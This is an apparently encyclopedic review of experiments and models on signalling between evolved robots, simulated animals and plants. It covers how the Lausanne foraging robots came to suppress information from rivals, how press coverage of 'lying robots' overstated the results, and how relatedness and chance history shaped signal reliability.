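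Some of this variation is probably measurement noise. Each robot's score is based on 100 tests, so a robot equally likely to approach or retreat would often score slightly below zero by chance. If every test ended in an approach or a retreat, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.16 in the data. Some robots certainly avoided blue light, but the 32.6% probably includes many that were more or less indifferent to it.

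In theory, a trait varies more within a population when selection on it is weak. Mitri and colleagues note that studies of living organisms had not confirmed this, perhaps because biologists usually must judge the strength of selection indirectly. In the robots, the average standard deviation of the response was 0.15 when lamp use could evolve and 0.13 when the light was random and more informative. The difference is small but statistically significant and in the predicted direction.

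Mitri and colleagues suggest that something similar might explain why some animals' signals vary so much when the interests of signallers and receivers conflict. Their example is moth camouflage, which varies widely within a species for reasons biologists have struggled to explain. In her thesis, Mitri extends the idea to animals that punish cheats. If punishment makes cheating rare, selection for punishing weakens, so both cheating and punishing may persist at low levels. These are hypotheses for biologists to test, as Mitri says in *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (Zyga, 2009): "We do not claim that our robots are the same as any animals".

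### Where the lost points went

Robots with working lamps scored 4.7% less than robots without them, which is odd if blue light still gave a little information about the food. The article does not discuss this, but Mitri's thesis does, by comparing robots' scores with their responses to blue light.

Robots slightly attracted to blue light, with a response of 0.09, had the best average score, 0.29. The 97.7% of robots with responses from −0.29 to 0.37 had scores that did not differ significantly from the best. The other 2.3%, which strongly avoided or approached blue light, averaged only 0.01 and collected almost nothing. Mitri concludes that these few robots account for the population's lower score.

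The low-scoring robots seem to account for only about half of the gap. If 2.3% of robots score 0.01 and the others score 0.29, the average is about 0.284, which is 2.2% below 0.29. The rest of the gap might come from differences within the large middle group that were too small to be significant, or from robots crowding one another at the food.

The thesis doesn't explain why lamps should lead to such failures, but part of the reason may be that lamps bring eight more weights into use, those that govern the response to blue light. Robots in the populations without lamps never saw blue light, so mutations in these weights did no harm. With working lamps, the same mutations could send a robot away from a crowded food source or make it follow any blue light it saw.

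### Suppression or deception?

The 2009 article uses the same breeding scheme that led Floreano and colleagues to report a deceptive signalling strategy in 2007. Mitri's thesis includes both studies and presents the 2009 study as an explanation of the 2007 result. In the introduction, Mitri writes that the earlier result "looks like" deception, but that on closer analysis the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and instead concealed information.

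The two data sets differ slightly. In the 2007 article, robots tended to approach blue light in 17 of the 20 replicates, whereas the significance level in the 2009 article is only possible if they did so in at least 18 of 20 in every generation from the 36th onwards. The 2007 article also reports that the attraction was still weakening over the last 200 generations, while the 2009 article describes a stable level. New runs or more careful measurement could explain both differences (the 2009 article used at least ten tests per robot, the 2007 article four). The behaviour is very likely the same, since in both data sets robots lit up less at the food than at the poison and were on average attracted to blue light.

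The robots' behaviour is better described as suppression than as deception. Unlike the 2007 article, the 2009 article reports separately how often robots lit up at the food, at the poison and in the rest of the arena, and it describes a decrease that was larger at the food than elsewhere. There is no sign that robots came to light up away from the food more often than their random ancestors did, which would be expected if selection had favoured luring others to the wrong place.

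The later results also help explain the robots' attraction to blue light. Even if each robot is less likely to light up at the food than elsewhere, the food can still be the brightest place in the arena because most of the robots are there. Suppose six robots are feeding with their lamps on 13% of the time, while the other four are scattered around the arena with theirs on 40% of the time (the 40% is invented). On average, 0.78 lamps are then lit in the 2.4% of the floor around the food and 1.6 in the rest of the arena, so the area around the food is still about 20 times as bright per unit of floor.

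Steering gently towards blue light was probably still useful, because the light remained a weak guide to the food until the end. In the 2009 account, selection maintained a weak attraction to the light, so the attraction was more than a leftover from earlier generations.

The behaviour also fits poorly with Mitri's definition of a deceptive signal. Robots with lamps scored lower than robots without them, but much of the loss fell on the few robots with extreme responses, and the typical robot did about as well as the best. The behaviour evolved because a robot that went dark at the food benefited when its rivals missed out on information. Nobody has shown that any robot benefited from sending its rivals the wrong way.

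This doesn't rule out false signalling. The published figures are averages over 20 replicates, and some robots may well have lit up in ways that misled others. Mitri and colleagues also measured selection only on lighting up at the food, so they could not have detected a benefit from lighting up elsewhere.

### Stories about lying robots

The press had already described the 2007 experiment differently. *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, by Abrams in Discover magazine, reported that "cheater" robots lit up to tell others that the poison was food and then went to eat in the dark. The claim about eating in the dark is close to what happened, but the experiment did not show robots using their lights to pass off poison as food. To light up there, a robot would have had to sit on the poison and lose points.

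Abrams also wrote of heroic robots that signalled danger and died to save others, presumably referring to the colonies that marked the poison. Robots there lost points, but no robot could die during a trial, and all members of a clonal colony had the same genome.

MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) described clans of robots that helped their own members and, when outsiders appeared, blinked far from the food to lead them away. No such encounter took place. The story combined two separate treatments, one with colonies made up entirely of clones and the other with colonies made up entirely of unrelated robots. The controller had no input that could have distinguished a relative from a stranger, so the robots could not have treated them differently.

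Coverage of the 2009 article often relied on Yong (2009), *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, which is mostly accurate despite its headline. Yong explains that crowding made the light a cue, and that selection against lighting up weakened as the light became less useful. But Yong also says that the robots evolved to "deceive one another". Other outlets emphasized that claim, and Strickland (2009), in *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive*, called the robots "greedy deception-bots".

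Popular Science (2009), which credited Yong's blog, introduced several errors. The first genomes were random, but the article said the first generation was programmed to light up at the food and help the group, which made the later robots seem to have betrayed their original purpose. It also said a third of the robots had evolved to look for liars by developing an aversion to blue light. About a third did have negative response scores, but Mitri and colleagues attribute this variation to weak selection. They give no evidence that avoiding blue light was a defence, and robots that strongly avoided it scored very badly.

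Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* summarized the experiment, in which the robots became "more secretive", fairly accurately, and then compared them with HAL 9000, the fictional computer whose makers ordered it to lie. HAL knew the truth and concealed it on instruction, whereas the robots had a weighted sum that turned a lamp on or off. Each robot's weights stayed fixed for its whole life, so it did not learn this behavior. The behavior changed because later generations inherited different weights.

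In one of two further stories from a 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, robots came to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to light up at the poison instead. The collection compares this to dishonest signalling in nature. The 2009 measurements suggest a less dramatic version, in which robots used their lamps less everywhere and least at the food.

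The other story appears in neither article. Some competing robots reportedly still lit up after finding the food, but then drove behind it so the food hid their light from the others. The collection cites only a personal communication for this story and gives no counts, scores or number of replicates.

The geometry makes it plausible that robots hid behind the food. The food source was 20 cm wide and a robot only 12 cm, so a tall enough source could hide a robot's lamp. The food also stood near a corner, so a robot on the corner side would have been hidden from much of the arena. But a robot could also end up there because the other places were taken. Evidence that hiding had evolved would have to show that robots were on that side more often than crowding alone would explain.

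If some robots did hide in this way, the two main measurements in the 2009 article would have given different results for them. These robots would have counted as revealing the food's location under the measure of how often robots lit up at the food, but not under the information index, because it used only the light that reached other robots' cameras.

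## Relatedness and chance history

In the 2007 and 2009 experiments, the robots in a group were either all clones or all unrelated, whereas most animal groups fall somewhere in between. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, bred robots at five levels of relatedness and measured how reliably their light indicated the food. Reliability increased with relatedness, but it still differed a great deal between populations with the same relatedness. Two later studies of robots that had nothing to gain from misleading each other help explain how such differences can arise.

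### Groups with a few outsiders

The robots, the arena and the scoring rule were much the same as before, but each population now had 100 groups of eight robots, and only six robots could fit around the food. The program always bred from the 160 robots with the highest individual scores, so the treatments differed only in how the program formed the groups.

For a relatedness of 0.25, each group contained three genomes, with three copies of the first, three of the second and two of the third. Six of the robots had two clones among their seven groupmates and the other two had one each, so r = (6 × 2/7 + 2 × 1/7)/8 = 0.25. Six clones and two robots unrelated to them or to each other gave 0.54, which is as close to one half as a group of eight can get, and seven clones and one unrelated robot gave 0.75. The other two treatments used eight different genomes (r = 0) and eight clones (r = 1).

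Few animals live in groups of seven clones and one unrelated individual. Mitri and colleagues argue that this unusual composition does not matter, because the robots could not direct their light at particular groupmates, so selection should depend only on average relatedness.

Thirty populations evolved at each level for 500 generations. In a control experiment, the robots could still light up but were blind to blue light, so they could not affect each other by lighting up.

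To measure reliability, the researchers used an index, R, that is the same as the 2009 study's information index except that it leaves out every time step in which a robot saw no blue light. Dimming alone therefore does not lower R. For the clones in an earlier version of the experiment, which Mitri describes in her thesis, the old index averaged 0.16 and R averaged 0.36.

Like the old index, R can be high when blue light consistently points away from the food, so a population that marks the poison can count as reliable. Unlike Mitri's definition of an unreliable signal, R does not depend on how well the receivers do.

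### More relatives, more reliable light

Across the 150 populations, R rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), and so did the average score (0.64). Among the blind populations, the score did not change significantly with relatedness, so the related robots did better because of the light, not because clones are easier to breed into good foragers. As relatedness rose, robots lit up more at the food and less at the poison and elsewhere in the arena.

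The score rose significantly as relatedness increased to 0.75 and then levelled off. Groups of seven clones and one outsider did as well as groups of eight clones.

Hamilton's rule predicts the direction of the trend. The rise may have been gradual because the fitness cost of attracting others varied with crowding at the food, unlike the fixed costs that Waibel and colleagues set by hand. The average could also rise gradually if each population ended up with either reliable or unreliable light, and higher relatedness only increased the share of populations with reliable light.

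Unrelated robots had less reliable light and lower scores than blind ones. The article attributes both differences to selection against informative light. This explains the difference in reliability, since blind robots gained nothing by going dark at the food and their light therefore remained informative. But it can't explain the difference in scores, because blind robots couldn't use the information. As in the earlier experiments, harmful mutations in the weights that control the response to blue light may partly explain why the unrelated robots scored lower.

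### Why lamp use was a poor guide

Biologists can rarely measure what a receiver perceives, so they often use how often an animal signals as a proxy for how reliable its signals are. That proxy would have been misleading for these robots. Robots with more relatives in their group lit up more at the food but less everywhere else, so total lamp use had no significant correlation with relatedness (0.1).

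Suppose robots spend half of each trial at the food. In one population, they turn on their blue lights half the time, whether or not they are at the food. In another, they always have their lights on at the food and never elsewhere. The lights are on 50% of the time in both populations, but in the second, every lit robot is at the food.

Lamp use was also a poor guide to the score. Among unrelated robots, populations that lit their lamps more scored lower (a correlation of −0.49). Among clones, they scored higher (0.88). At the three intermediate levels of relatedness, lamp use and the score were not significantly related. Reliability, by contrast, had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the score at every level of relatedness above zero.

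The high figure for clones probably reflects the two signalling conventions of 2007, since robots that mark the food score higher and keep their lamps on for longer. If so, lamp use predicted the score because it indicated which convention a population had.

These correlations also depend on having enough populations. The thesis had 20 populations per relatedness level, compared with 30 in the article. At a relatedness of 0.54, lamp use had a significant negative correlation with score in the thesis (−0.53), but the correlation was not significant in the article.

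The robots could light their lamps without penalty, which is not true of many animal signals. In a further experiment, robots lost 0.04 points for each time step with the lamp on, or up to 48 points in a trial of 1,200 steps. Total lamp use then did rise with relatedness (0.48), and at the three highest levels of relatedness it was associated with higher scores. This makes sense if the penalty led selection to remove light that helped no robot.

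Mitri and colleagues conclude that reliability goes with higher scores whether or not light is costly. Their data mostly support this, but when light was costly and relatedness was 0.25, the correlation was negative (−0.35) and just short of significance.

Two animal examples from the article show why how much animals signal can be a misleading measure of their honesty. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls among relatives. Biologists interpret both as more honest signalling among kin. Begging harder takes food from a chick's nestmates, whereas a squirrel's alarm call helps its neighbours.

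One way to avoid the problem is to measure the response as well. In the bacteria that Popat and colleagues bred, lower relatedness reduced both the activity of a gene for making the signal and the output of the digestive enzymes that the signal controls.

### Two ways to share one food source

Relatedness accounted for only about a third of the variance in reliability (the correlation was 0.58, and 0.58² ≈ 0.34). R varied even among the clonal populations in the thesis, which all had the same incentives, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

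*Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* (Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, 2012) examines how populations with identical incentives come to differ. The experiment did not study deception. Each group consisted of 20 clones, so a robot that misled its groupmates would only have harmed copies of its own genome.

The robots searched for a single food source in an arena with no poison. They could detect the food only when they were on top of it. Each robot could give off blue and green light and see both colours. Twenty populations evolved separately for 1,000 generations in identical arenas.

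In every population, the robots came to mark the food with one of the two colours, which they showed 86% of the time while feeding. Robots in 11 populations hardly used the other colour, while those in the remaining nine often showed it away from the food, so it marked places without food. The populations with one signal scored 0.196 on average, about a sixth more than the 0.168 of those with two.

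The split began within the first ten generations. In the one-signal populations, the food signal soon became more common than the search signal, which had almost disappeared by generation 50. In the two-signal populations, the food signal developed more slowly, and the search signal was always at least as common.

To find out when each signal began to matter, Wischmann and colleagues went back to every generation of every population and blocked one signal at a time. Blocking the search signal lowered the scores of the two-signal populations in every generation after the first, but never significantly changed the scores of the one-signal populations.

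The two-signal populations did not switch to the more efficient system, although the scoring rule allowed it. Wischmann and colleagues attribute this to a fitness valley, like the one that may have separated the two conventions of 2007. The evidence for a valley is better here, because blocking the search signal creates one of the intermediate forms, and that form scored worse. It has lost the signal but still has the responses that evolved with it.

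They attribute the split itself to chance differences in the order in which mutation and recombination produced new traits. But blocking the search signal already lowered scores in the second generation, so the random genomes of the first generation may have mattered as much as anything that arose later. Restarting evolution many times from the genomes of generation 1, and again from those of generation 10, would show how early the outcome was settled.

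### When the populations met

Wischmann and colleagues then paired every population with every other, putting ten robots from each into an arena together. At most 14 robots could feed at once. The one-signal populations lost 43.6% of their score, and the two-signal populations lost 16.1%. This reversed their ranking, with the two-signal populations now averaging 0.140 and the one-signal populations 0.111.

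No population had met another during its evolution, so selection could not have favoured any signal for its effect on rivals. But a signal can mislead a stranger without having evolved to do so. If one population marks food in blue and another shows blue while searching, the second population's searching robots would attract robots of the first to empty floor. One-signal robots rarely light up away from the food, so they would mislead strangers less often. This might explain part of the reversal, and comparing pairs with matching and opposite colours would test this explanation. Even if it is right, the search signal would not be deceptive in Mitri's sense, since it did not evolve because it harmed its receivers.

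### A compass to the food

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, varied how much each robot could find out on its own. Two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in teaching and research, looked for a feeding zone that they could detect only when on top of it. Each could send a signal with no content, but the other could sense its direction and strength. The zone had room for both. The robots were clones, and selection acted on their average time at the food, so this was not an experiment on deception either.

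In one condition, the robots also received the direction and proximity of the food. Signalling fell below 1.5% by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90. The best team spent 93% of its time at the food, and blocking the signal made no difference to its score.

The compass condition consisted of a single run, so it provides little evidence that a signal disappears when it carries no new information, although the idea is plausible. Two of the six runs with the same type of controller but no compass also ended without a signal, so this outcome would be unsurprising even if the compass had no effect on signalling. Signalling also carried no penalty, so robots gained nothing by staying silent. The high score is better evidence than the lack of signalling, because it shows that a signal could have added little.

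The six runs without a compass took place in two arenas, three in each. Each score below is the share of time that the best team's robots spent at the food.

| Arena | Strategy | Signalling at the food | Signalling elsewhere | Score | Score with signal blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m square | Marks the food | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.460 |
| 1 m square | No signal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.574 | 0.571 |
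| 1 m square | Beacon | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.103 |
| 1.5 m square | Marks the food | 98.9% | 2.5% | 0.551 | 0.378 |
| 1.5 m square | No signal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.387 | 0.389 |
| 1.5 m square | Beacon | 78.3% | 97.9% | 0.229 | 0.082 |

In the small arena, the three teams reached almost the same score in different ways. The beacon robots signalled nearly all the time and paused only occasionally at the food. Their signalling resembled that of the unrelated robots from 2009, which also lit up less at the food than elsewhere. But the beacon robots shared a score and used each other's signals to find the food, so the same pattern can come from hiding information or from sharing it.

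The drop to 0.103 exaggerates how much the beacon helped. As Montes-Gonzalez points out, a network that receives a signal almost constantly may malfunction without it, whatever information the signal carries. A second test kept the signals but gave them random directions. The beacon team's score fell to 0.203, which confirms that the robots used the direction.

The team that marked the food in the small arena performed worse with random directions (0.353) than with no signal (0.460). Robots that have evolved to follow an honest signal can do worse with false information than with none.

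Montes-Gonzalez expected the larger arena to make communication more common, but two of three runs used the signal in each arena. Marking the food did become more valuable in the larger arena, where it clearly outperformed searching alone. It is therefore hard to accept the article's suggestion that communication emerges in proportion to the value of the information. Three runs are also too few to show a trend either way. With two of three communicating, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion is 9% to 99%. Montes-Gonzalez acknowledges that the runs cannot show how often each strategy arises.

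The ranking of the strategies is uncertain for the same reason. When the small-arena teams moved to the large arena without further evolution, the beacon team's score fell 23%, to roughly 0.46, and the silent team's fell 36%, to roughly 0.37, so the beacon team stayed ahead. But among the teams that evolved in the large arena, the beacon team came last. The article describes the two rankings as the same, but only the top strategy, marking the food, is the same in both.

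### How far the incentives predict the outcome

In *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review of research on communication between robots, Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) relate a swarm's performance to how closely each robot's interest matches the group's and how much the robot benefits from helping its relatives. They expect a swarm to come closer to the best collective outcome as either incentive increases, and warn that competition can make communication less efficient. The 2011 study supports this, since reliability and scores both rose with relatedness while the rest of the task stayed the same.

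But the robots in the 2012 study had the strongest possible incentives of both kinds, and nine of the 20 populations still settled on the less efficient system. The review describes the end point of evolution as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The incentives determine which states are equilibria, and a task can have several, like the two conventions in the 2007 study. A population's early history can determine which one it reaches.

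The outcome was more uniform when the robots' interests conflicted. In the 2011 study, light was unreliable in all 30 populations of unrelated robots. This may be because hiding information takes less coordination than sharing it. A robot can benefit from keeping its lamp off on its own, whereas a useful signal needs a matching response. The uniformity is also partly a result of the measure, R, which is low whenever light is a poor guide to the food. Populations with equally low R can still use their lamps in different ways.

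Misleading signals in animals can also take different forms under the same incentive. Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, gives an example from three kinds of fish whose females prefer large males. Growing a larger body is difficult, and the males have instead evolved ornaments that make them look bigger. Male swordtails have a long tail extension, male sailfin mollies an enlarged dorsal fin, and male mosquitofish a large gonopodium, the fin they use for mating. Female sailfin mollies would have responded to a sword too. When researchers digitally added swords to male sailfin mollies in videos, the females preferred those males.

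## Simpler simulated agents and mathematical models

The Lausanne robots benefited from hiding food partly because they could not all fit around it. Other researchers have studied signalling between rivals in models without cameras or crowding, some of which use only a few inherited numbers. In most of these models, too, individuals are worse off if they inform their rivals. Depending on the model, communication then collapses, partly survives or never starts.

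### Information parasites

Early simulations of communication rewarded speakers directly when their listeners did better, so speakers had no reason to lie. Ackley and Littman (1994) removed that reward in *Altruism in the evolution of communication*. They spread a large population over a grid and let individuals talk mostly to those they also bred with, so listeners were usually relatives. Truthful communication still evolved, but so did "information parasites" that exploited it.

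Tal (1998), in notes for a Tel Aviv University seminar on the paper, describes a grid of 128 × 128 sites with eight individuals at each. A 550-bit genome specified each individual's neural network. All eight individuals at a site faced the same arrangement of food and predators, but each could see only a short way, so hearing from the others helped. The highest possible score without communication was −12, while the best communicators reached 142.

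Whether communicators survived depended on how individuals moved between groups. When migration was random, a communicating type that could score 26 appeared and then almost died out because a type that scored −12 misled it. The same thing happened to a type that could score 58 when migration was partly random and partly based on score. Communication lasted only when all migration depended on score, which prevented a single misleading individual from wiping out a high-scoring group.

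These scores were measured in groups of clones, where the misleading type did no better than individuals that never communicated. It presumably spread because groupmates competed to reproduce, so lowering their scores was as useful as raising its own. The Lausanne robots that stayed dark had a similar advantage, since they did best among robots that lit up.

Tal mentions that Ackley and Littman ran each version only once or twice, so the effect of the migration rule is uncertain. The notes also include no description of what the misleading individuals did, so it is hard to compare these individuals with the robots in detail.

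### Threats that exaggerate

An animal that looks ready to fight may win food without fighting, so it can gain by looking more aggressive than it is. In *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving* (1995), De Bourcier and Wheeler let simulated animals, or animats, evolve how much they exaggerated their aggression.

Thirty animats started on a flat square with 1,200 particles of food. Each had an aggression level, A, which rose when it moved towards another animat and slowly fell when it did not. If two animats touched, they fought, and each lost 100 units of energy per time step, more than two particles of food supplied. Whenever another animat was in sight, an animat gave off a threat of strength

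S = A + (C/100) × A

where C is an inherited number from 0 to 100. At C = 0 the threat matches the animat's real aggression, and at C = 100 it is twice as strong. Animats tended to move away from threats, and more so from strong ones. The experiment had no scoring rule. An animat that built up 1,000 units of energy produced an offspring, and one that ran out of energy disappeared.

Threats used energy in proportion to their strength. At the low rate, an honest threat from an animat with the starting aggression of 100 used 0.2 units, a fifth of what the animat used to exist for one time step. At this rate, the most extreme exaggerators, with C above 75, did best in every run. At a rate a hundred times higher, animats with C below 50 took over, though some exaggeration was still advantageous. When de Bourcier and Wheeler raised the rate much further to force honesty, the whole population died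 out.

These animats could not evolve to take threats less seriously. In a second experiment, each animat therefore inherited another number, K, from 0 to 200, and reacted to a threat as if it had K% of its actual strength. The formula for threats became S = A × C/100, with C also between 0 and 200, so that animats could understate their aggression as well.

When making threats carried little penalty, the animats that exaggerated most (C above 150) dominated for most of the run, and so did those that gave threats the most weight (K above 150). An animat with both traits, facing another like itself, reacted as if its rival were between 2.25 and 4 times as aggressive as it really was. De Bourcier and Wheeler's explanation for why animats heeded exaggerated threats is that they had no other information about rivals, and those that ignored threats got into more fights.

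When threats carried a large penalty, most animats understated their aggression (C below 50) and receivers compensated with a high K. If C is 50 and K is 200, the receiver reacts exactly as it would to an honest threat, but the sender incurs half the penalty.

Receivers probably kept responding because the threats stayed informative. A threat was always a multiple of the sender's real aggression, so if every animat signalled double its real aggression, the more aggressive animat still made the stronger threat. This is closer to inflation than to deception in Mitri's sense, since animats that gave threats little weight did worse than those that heeded them.

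In *Tough guys don't dance* (1998), Noble simulated contests without this built-in link. Two animats competed for a resource worth 100 points by moving along a line, where one end meant fleeing and the other meant attacking. Reaching either end took at least four steps, so each animat could watch what the other seemed about to do. Each also had a random fighting ability that its opponent could not see. A five-neuron network controlled the moves, and nothing forced a weak animat to move differently from a strong one.

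After 5,000 generations, animats that could watch their opponents move fought about as often as blind ones, and their scores were not clearly different. Animats that could see their opponents' strength directly fought less and scored much higher.

In a typical run, the weakest animats opened with an aggressive move about a third of the time. Noble calls this bluffing, but weak animats won about as often when their opponents were blind, so there is little sign that the bluffs deceived opponents. An aggressive opening can succeed because some opponents were going to flee anyway.

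Noble concludes that the finding in Wheeler and de Bourcier's *How Not to Murder Your Neighbor* (1995), that high costs could keep threats honest, does not generalize to these contests. The reason may be that every threat in Wheeler and de Bourcier's model contained some truth about the sender's aggression, while in Noble's model any connection between movement and strength had to evolve.

### A game with two players

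*Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999) reduced the problem to a game. A signaller knows whether some state of the world is "high" or "low", for example whether it has found food. It can send a signal at a cost C_S or stay silent. The receiver doesn't know the state and can respond at a cost C_R, for example by coming over. If the receiver responds when the state is high, the signaller gets a payoff of P_S and the receiver gets P_R. Either payoff can be negative.

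An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone has adopted it. Signalling only in the high state, and responding only to signals, is stable if

P_S > C_S > 0 and P_R > C_R > 0

The sender and the receiver of a signal must both have a positive net payoff. A robot that attracts rivals to a crowded food source does not meet this condition, because the rivals' payoff (P_R) is positive but its own (P_S) is negative.

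Noble also simulated the game, because a strategy can be common for a while without being stable. With both costs set at 1, populations of 100 evolved for 500 generations at every combination of whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5. Some populations started out honest and trusting, and others silent. Where the players' interests conflicted, neither group was communicating by the end.

Silent populations sometimes stayed silent even when both sides would have gained from communication. If P_R is 3 and the state is high half the time, a receiver that always responds earns 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 per game on average. Honest signals would double this to 1 by letting the receiver avoid wasted responses. But the signaller already gets its payoff every time, so it would only lose by signalling.

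This game gives signallers no reason to lie, because a receiver's response doesn't affect the signaller's payoff when the state is low. Noble therefore tried a version in which signallers gained from a response whatever the state. Communication broke down almost completely, and receivers either always responded or never did. Communication largely recovered when signalling in the low state reduced the signaller's payoff by five times the usual amount, in line with the handicap principle.

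Signallers did exploit receivers in two other versions. In both, signals varied in strength and receivers responded to those above a threshold. In one version, receivers earned a bonus for having a low threshold, as they might if the same sense also helped them find food. In the other, the threshold mutated ten times more slowly than the signals did. The cause of exploitation in the second version is unclear. Receivers may have had too little time to adapt, but where exploitation was strongest, Noble found about the same average threshold with and without the slower mutation.

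Noble also put the population on a 10 × 10 grid, where individuals played and bred with their neighbours. Communication became more reliable, but only where both sides already gained from it. Signallers did not evolve to inform their neighbours at a loss to themselves, or even when informing them brought no gross gain or loss. This seems to conflict with Ackley and Littman's result. Noble, crediting Ezequiel Di Paolo, notes that Ackley and Littman assumed, but did not formally show, that kinship between neighbours explained the truthful speakers.

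### Agents with a light and four numbers

Blythe and Scott-Phillips, who left conflict out of their grid model, call its four inherited numbers brightness (b), contrast (c), mobility (m) and directionality (d). Contrast ties an agent's light to the presence or absence of food, and directionality makes it move towards or away from lights. Two products summarize the behaviour:

A = b × c and R = m × d

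If A and R are both close to 1, agents light up when they are on food, and other agents come. An agent with b = 0.8 and c = 0.5 has A = 0.4. It often uses its light, but the light is only a moderate guide to food.

The two routes to communication that they found are known in biology as ritualization and sensory manipulation. In ritualization, an informative action comes first and others evolve to respond to it. Territorial marking with urine, for example, began with animals leaving their territory to urinate. In sensory manipulation, the response comes first. For example, female insects of many species already gave priority to large prey, so males could gain a chance to mate by offering them food.

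Neither route led to senders exploiting receivers, but the design made this impossible because the other agents could not see the light of a mutant that began to cheat.

When agents already moved towards lights, unreliable light still hindered communication, which developed less often if contrast could mutate than if it was fixed at 1. Agents could then drift into using their lights away from food, even though none gained by it. Letting directionality mutate had no such effect when agents already lit up on food. An earlier mathematical model by the same researchers suggests that real incentives to cheat would also favour the route that starts with an action, because the action must already benefit whoever performs it.

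The Lausanne robots took this route, since their random lamp use was a cue to the food before they evolved to respond to it.

Starting with varied behaviour also seems to have helped in *NoiseWorld*, a simulation described in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues, 2016). Its robots reproduced whenever two of them met. Each had access to its own position and could send a single number to its nearest neighbour. The robots began with random equations for moving and signalling, and communication evolved in 99 of 100 runs.

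These robots had some conflict of interest, although Grouchy and colleagues describe them as having none. A third robot could sometimes overhear one side of an exchange and might reach the potential mate first. In nine runs, the robots evolved signals that revealed a position only when combined with the other robot's replies. Grouchy and colleagues suggest that eavesdropping may have contributed to this, but they did not test the idea. If they are right, the robots were hiding information from rivals while sharing it with a partner.

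A cue can last when sender and receiver share a score. In the experiment by Bernard and colleagues, after 25,000 generations, 38 of 40 populations still relied on when the signal arrived.

### Plants that hide an attack

When a caterpillar attacks a tomato plant, other tomato plants connected to it by underground fungi produce more defensive enzymes. Some biologists have interpreted this as a warning from the attacked plant. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine whether such a warning could evolve.

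The model divides an infinite population into patches of N plants. In some generations herbivores attack, starting with one random plant in each patch. This plant loses d, measured in offspring. It can warn its neighbours, but loses up to c by doing so. A neighbour that responds fully to a full warning loses s by defending itself, but avoids the loss d when the attack reaches it. Because s < d, each neighbour gains d − s from a warning. The plants then produce offspring, which compete for the N places in the patch, and some of the survivors migrate.

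Warnings never evolve in this model. Sending one lowers the sender's fitness by c and helps its neighbours produce more offspring, which compete with the sender's own. With less migration, the neighbours are more closely related to the sender, which would normally favour helping them. But their offspring also compete with more of the sender's relatives, which cancels the benefit of helping closer kin.

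Scott and colleagues then replaced the warning with a cue. The attacked plant now gives off information, such as a chemical released by damaged leaves, unless it pays c to suppress it. Suppression is favoured when

d − s > c

In words, it evolves when being caught unprepared costs each neighbour more than suppression costs the attacked plant. The number of plants in the patch makes no difference. (One sentence in the article states the condition the wrong way round, but the caption of a figure gives it correctly.)

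Suppose that each of three plants would normally produce 100 seeds, that an attack costs 10 seeds and that defence costs 2. If the attacked plant gives off the cue, it produces 90 seeds and each neighbour produces 98, so the attacked plant supplies 31.5% of the patch's seeds. If it suppresses the cue at a cost of 5 seeds, it produces 85 and each neighbour produces 90, so the attacked plant's share rises to 32.1%. If suppression costs 9 seeds, its share is 31.0%, and giving off the cue is better.

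Suppression therefore fails to evolve when c is larger than d − s. This can happen because suppression greatly reduces the plant's own fitness, or because the information is of little use to the neighbours, for instance when defence reduces their fitness almost as much as the attack would. Scott and colleagues think that real plants may be unable to suppress every cue because an attack releases so many chemicals. The tomato plants may be detecting cues that an attacked neighbour would lose more by suppressing than by releasing.

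Scott and colleagues find that selection favours suppression when relatedness within a patch is low and competition is local. Both conditions make a neighbour's loss more useful to the attacked plant. Honest warnings become possible if plants can direct them at relatives, or if the relatives they warn are not the plants they compete with.

The Lausanne program created this second situation by grouping clones together. The robots in a colony were relatives, but they competed for places in the next generation with robots from all 100 colonies. In the plant model, a plant's relatives and competitors share its patch. This difference explains why relatedness was enough to make the robots helpful but does not make the plants warn each other. It may also explain why Noble's grid did not produce altruistic signals.

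The robots and the plants also benefit from hiding information for different reasons. An unrelated robot gained by keeping its own place at the food. Lowering its nine groupmates' scores barely improved its rank, because they made up less than 1% of its competitors. An attacked plant gains nothing directly from suppression and benefits only because its neighbours do worse.

### What remains of communication

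The robots faced no penalty for turning off their lamps, so under the condition described for plants, they should have suppressed their light completely. They suppressed it only partly, and some features of the models help explain why.

In the plant model, neighbours always respond to a cue, so hiding the cue remains just as valuable when it becomes rare. For the robots, by contrast, turning off their light became less valuable as their attraction to blue light weakened.

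The robots also had much longer genomes. In Noble's simple game, a genome has four bits, each with a 1% chance of mutating, so about 4% of offspring carry a mutation. At the same rate, about 93% of offspring with the robots' 264-bit genomes would carry one. Selection can keep a four-bit population almost silent, but mutation kept producing robots that lit up at the food.

False signalling is harder to sustain than hiding, because it works only while others respond. Scott and colleagues found that plants could gain from raising false alarms, which make their neighbours waste resources on defence. But the neighbours then evolve to ignore alarms, so the advantage is temporary. De Bourcier and Wheeler's exaggerators avoided this problem because their threats still contained information that receivers needed.

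False alarms can also persist if they are rare enough. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, warns meerkats of approaching predators, but it occasionally gives the alarm when there is no predator and steals the food the meerkats leave behind. The meerkats still benefit from fleeing because most alarms are real.

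## Digital organisms that mimic and play dead

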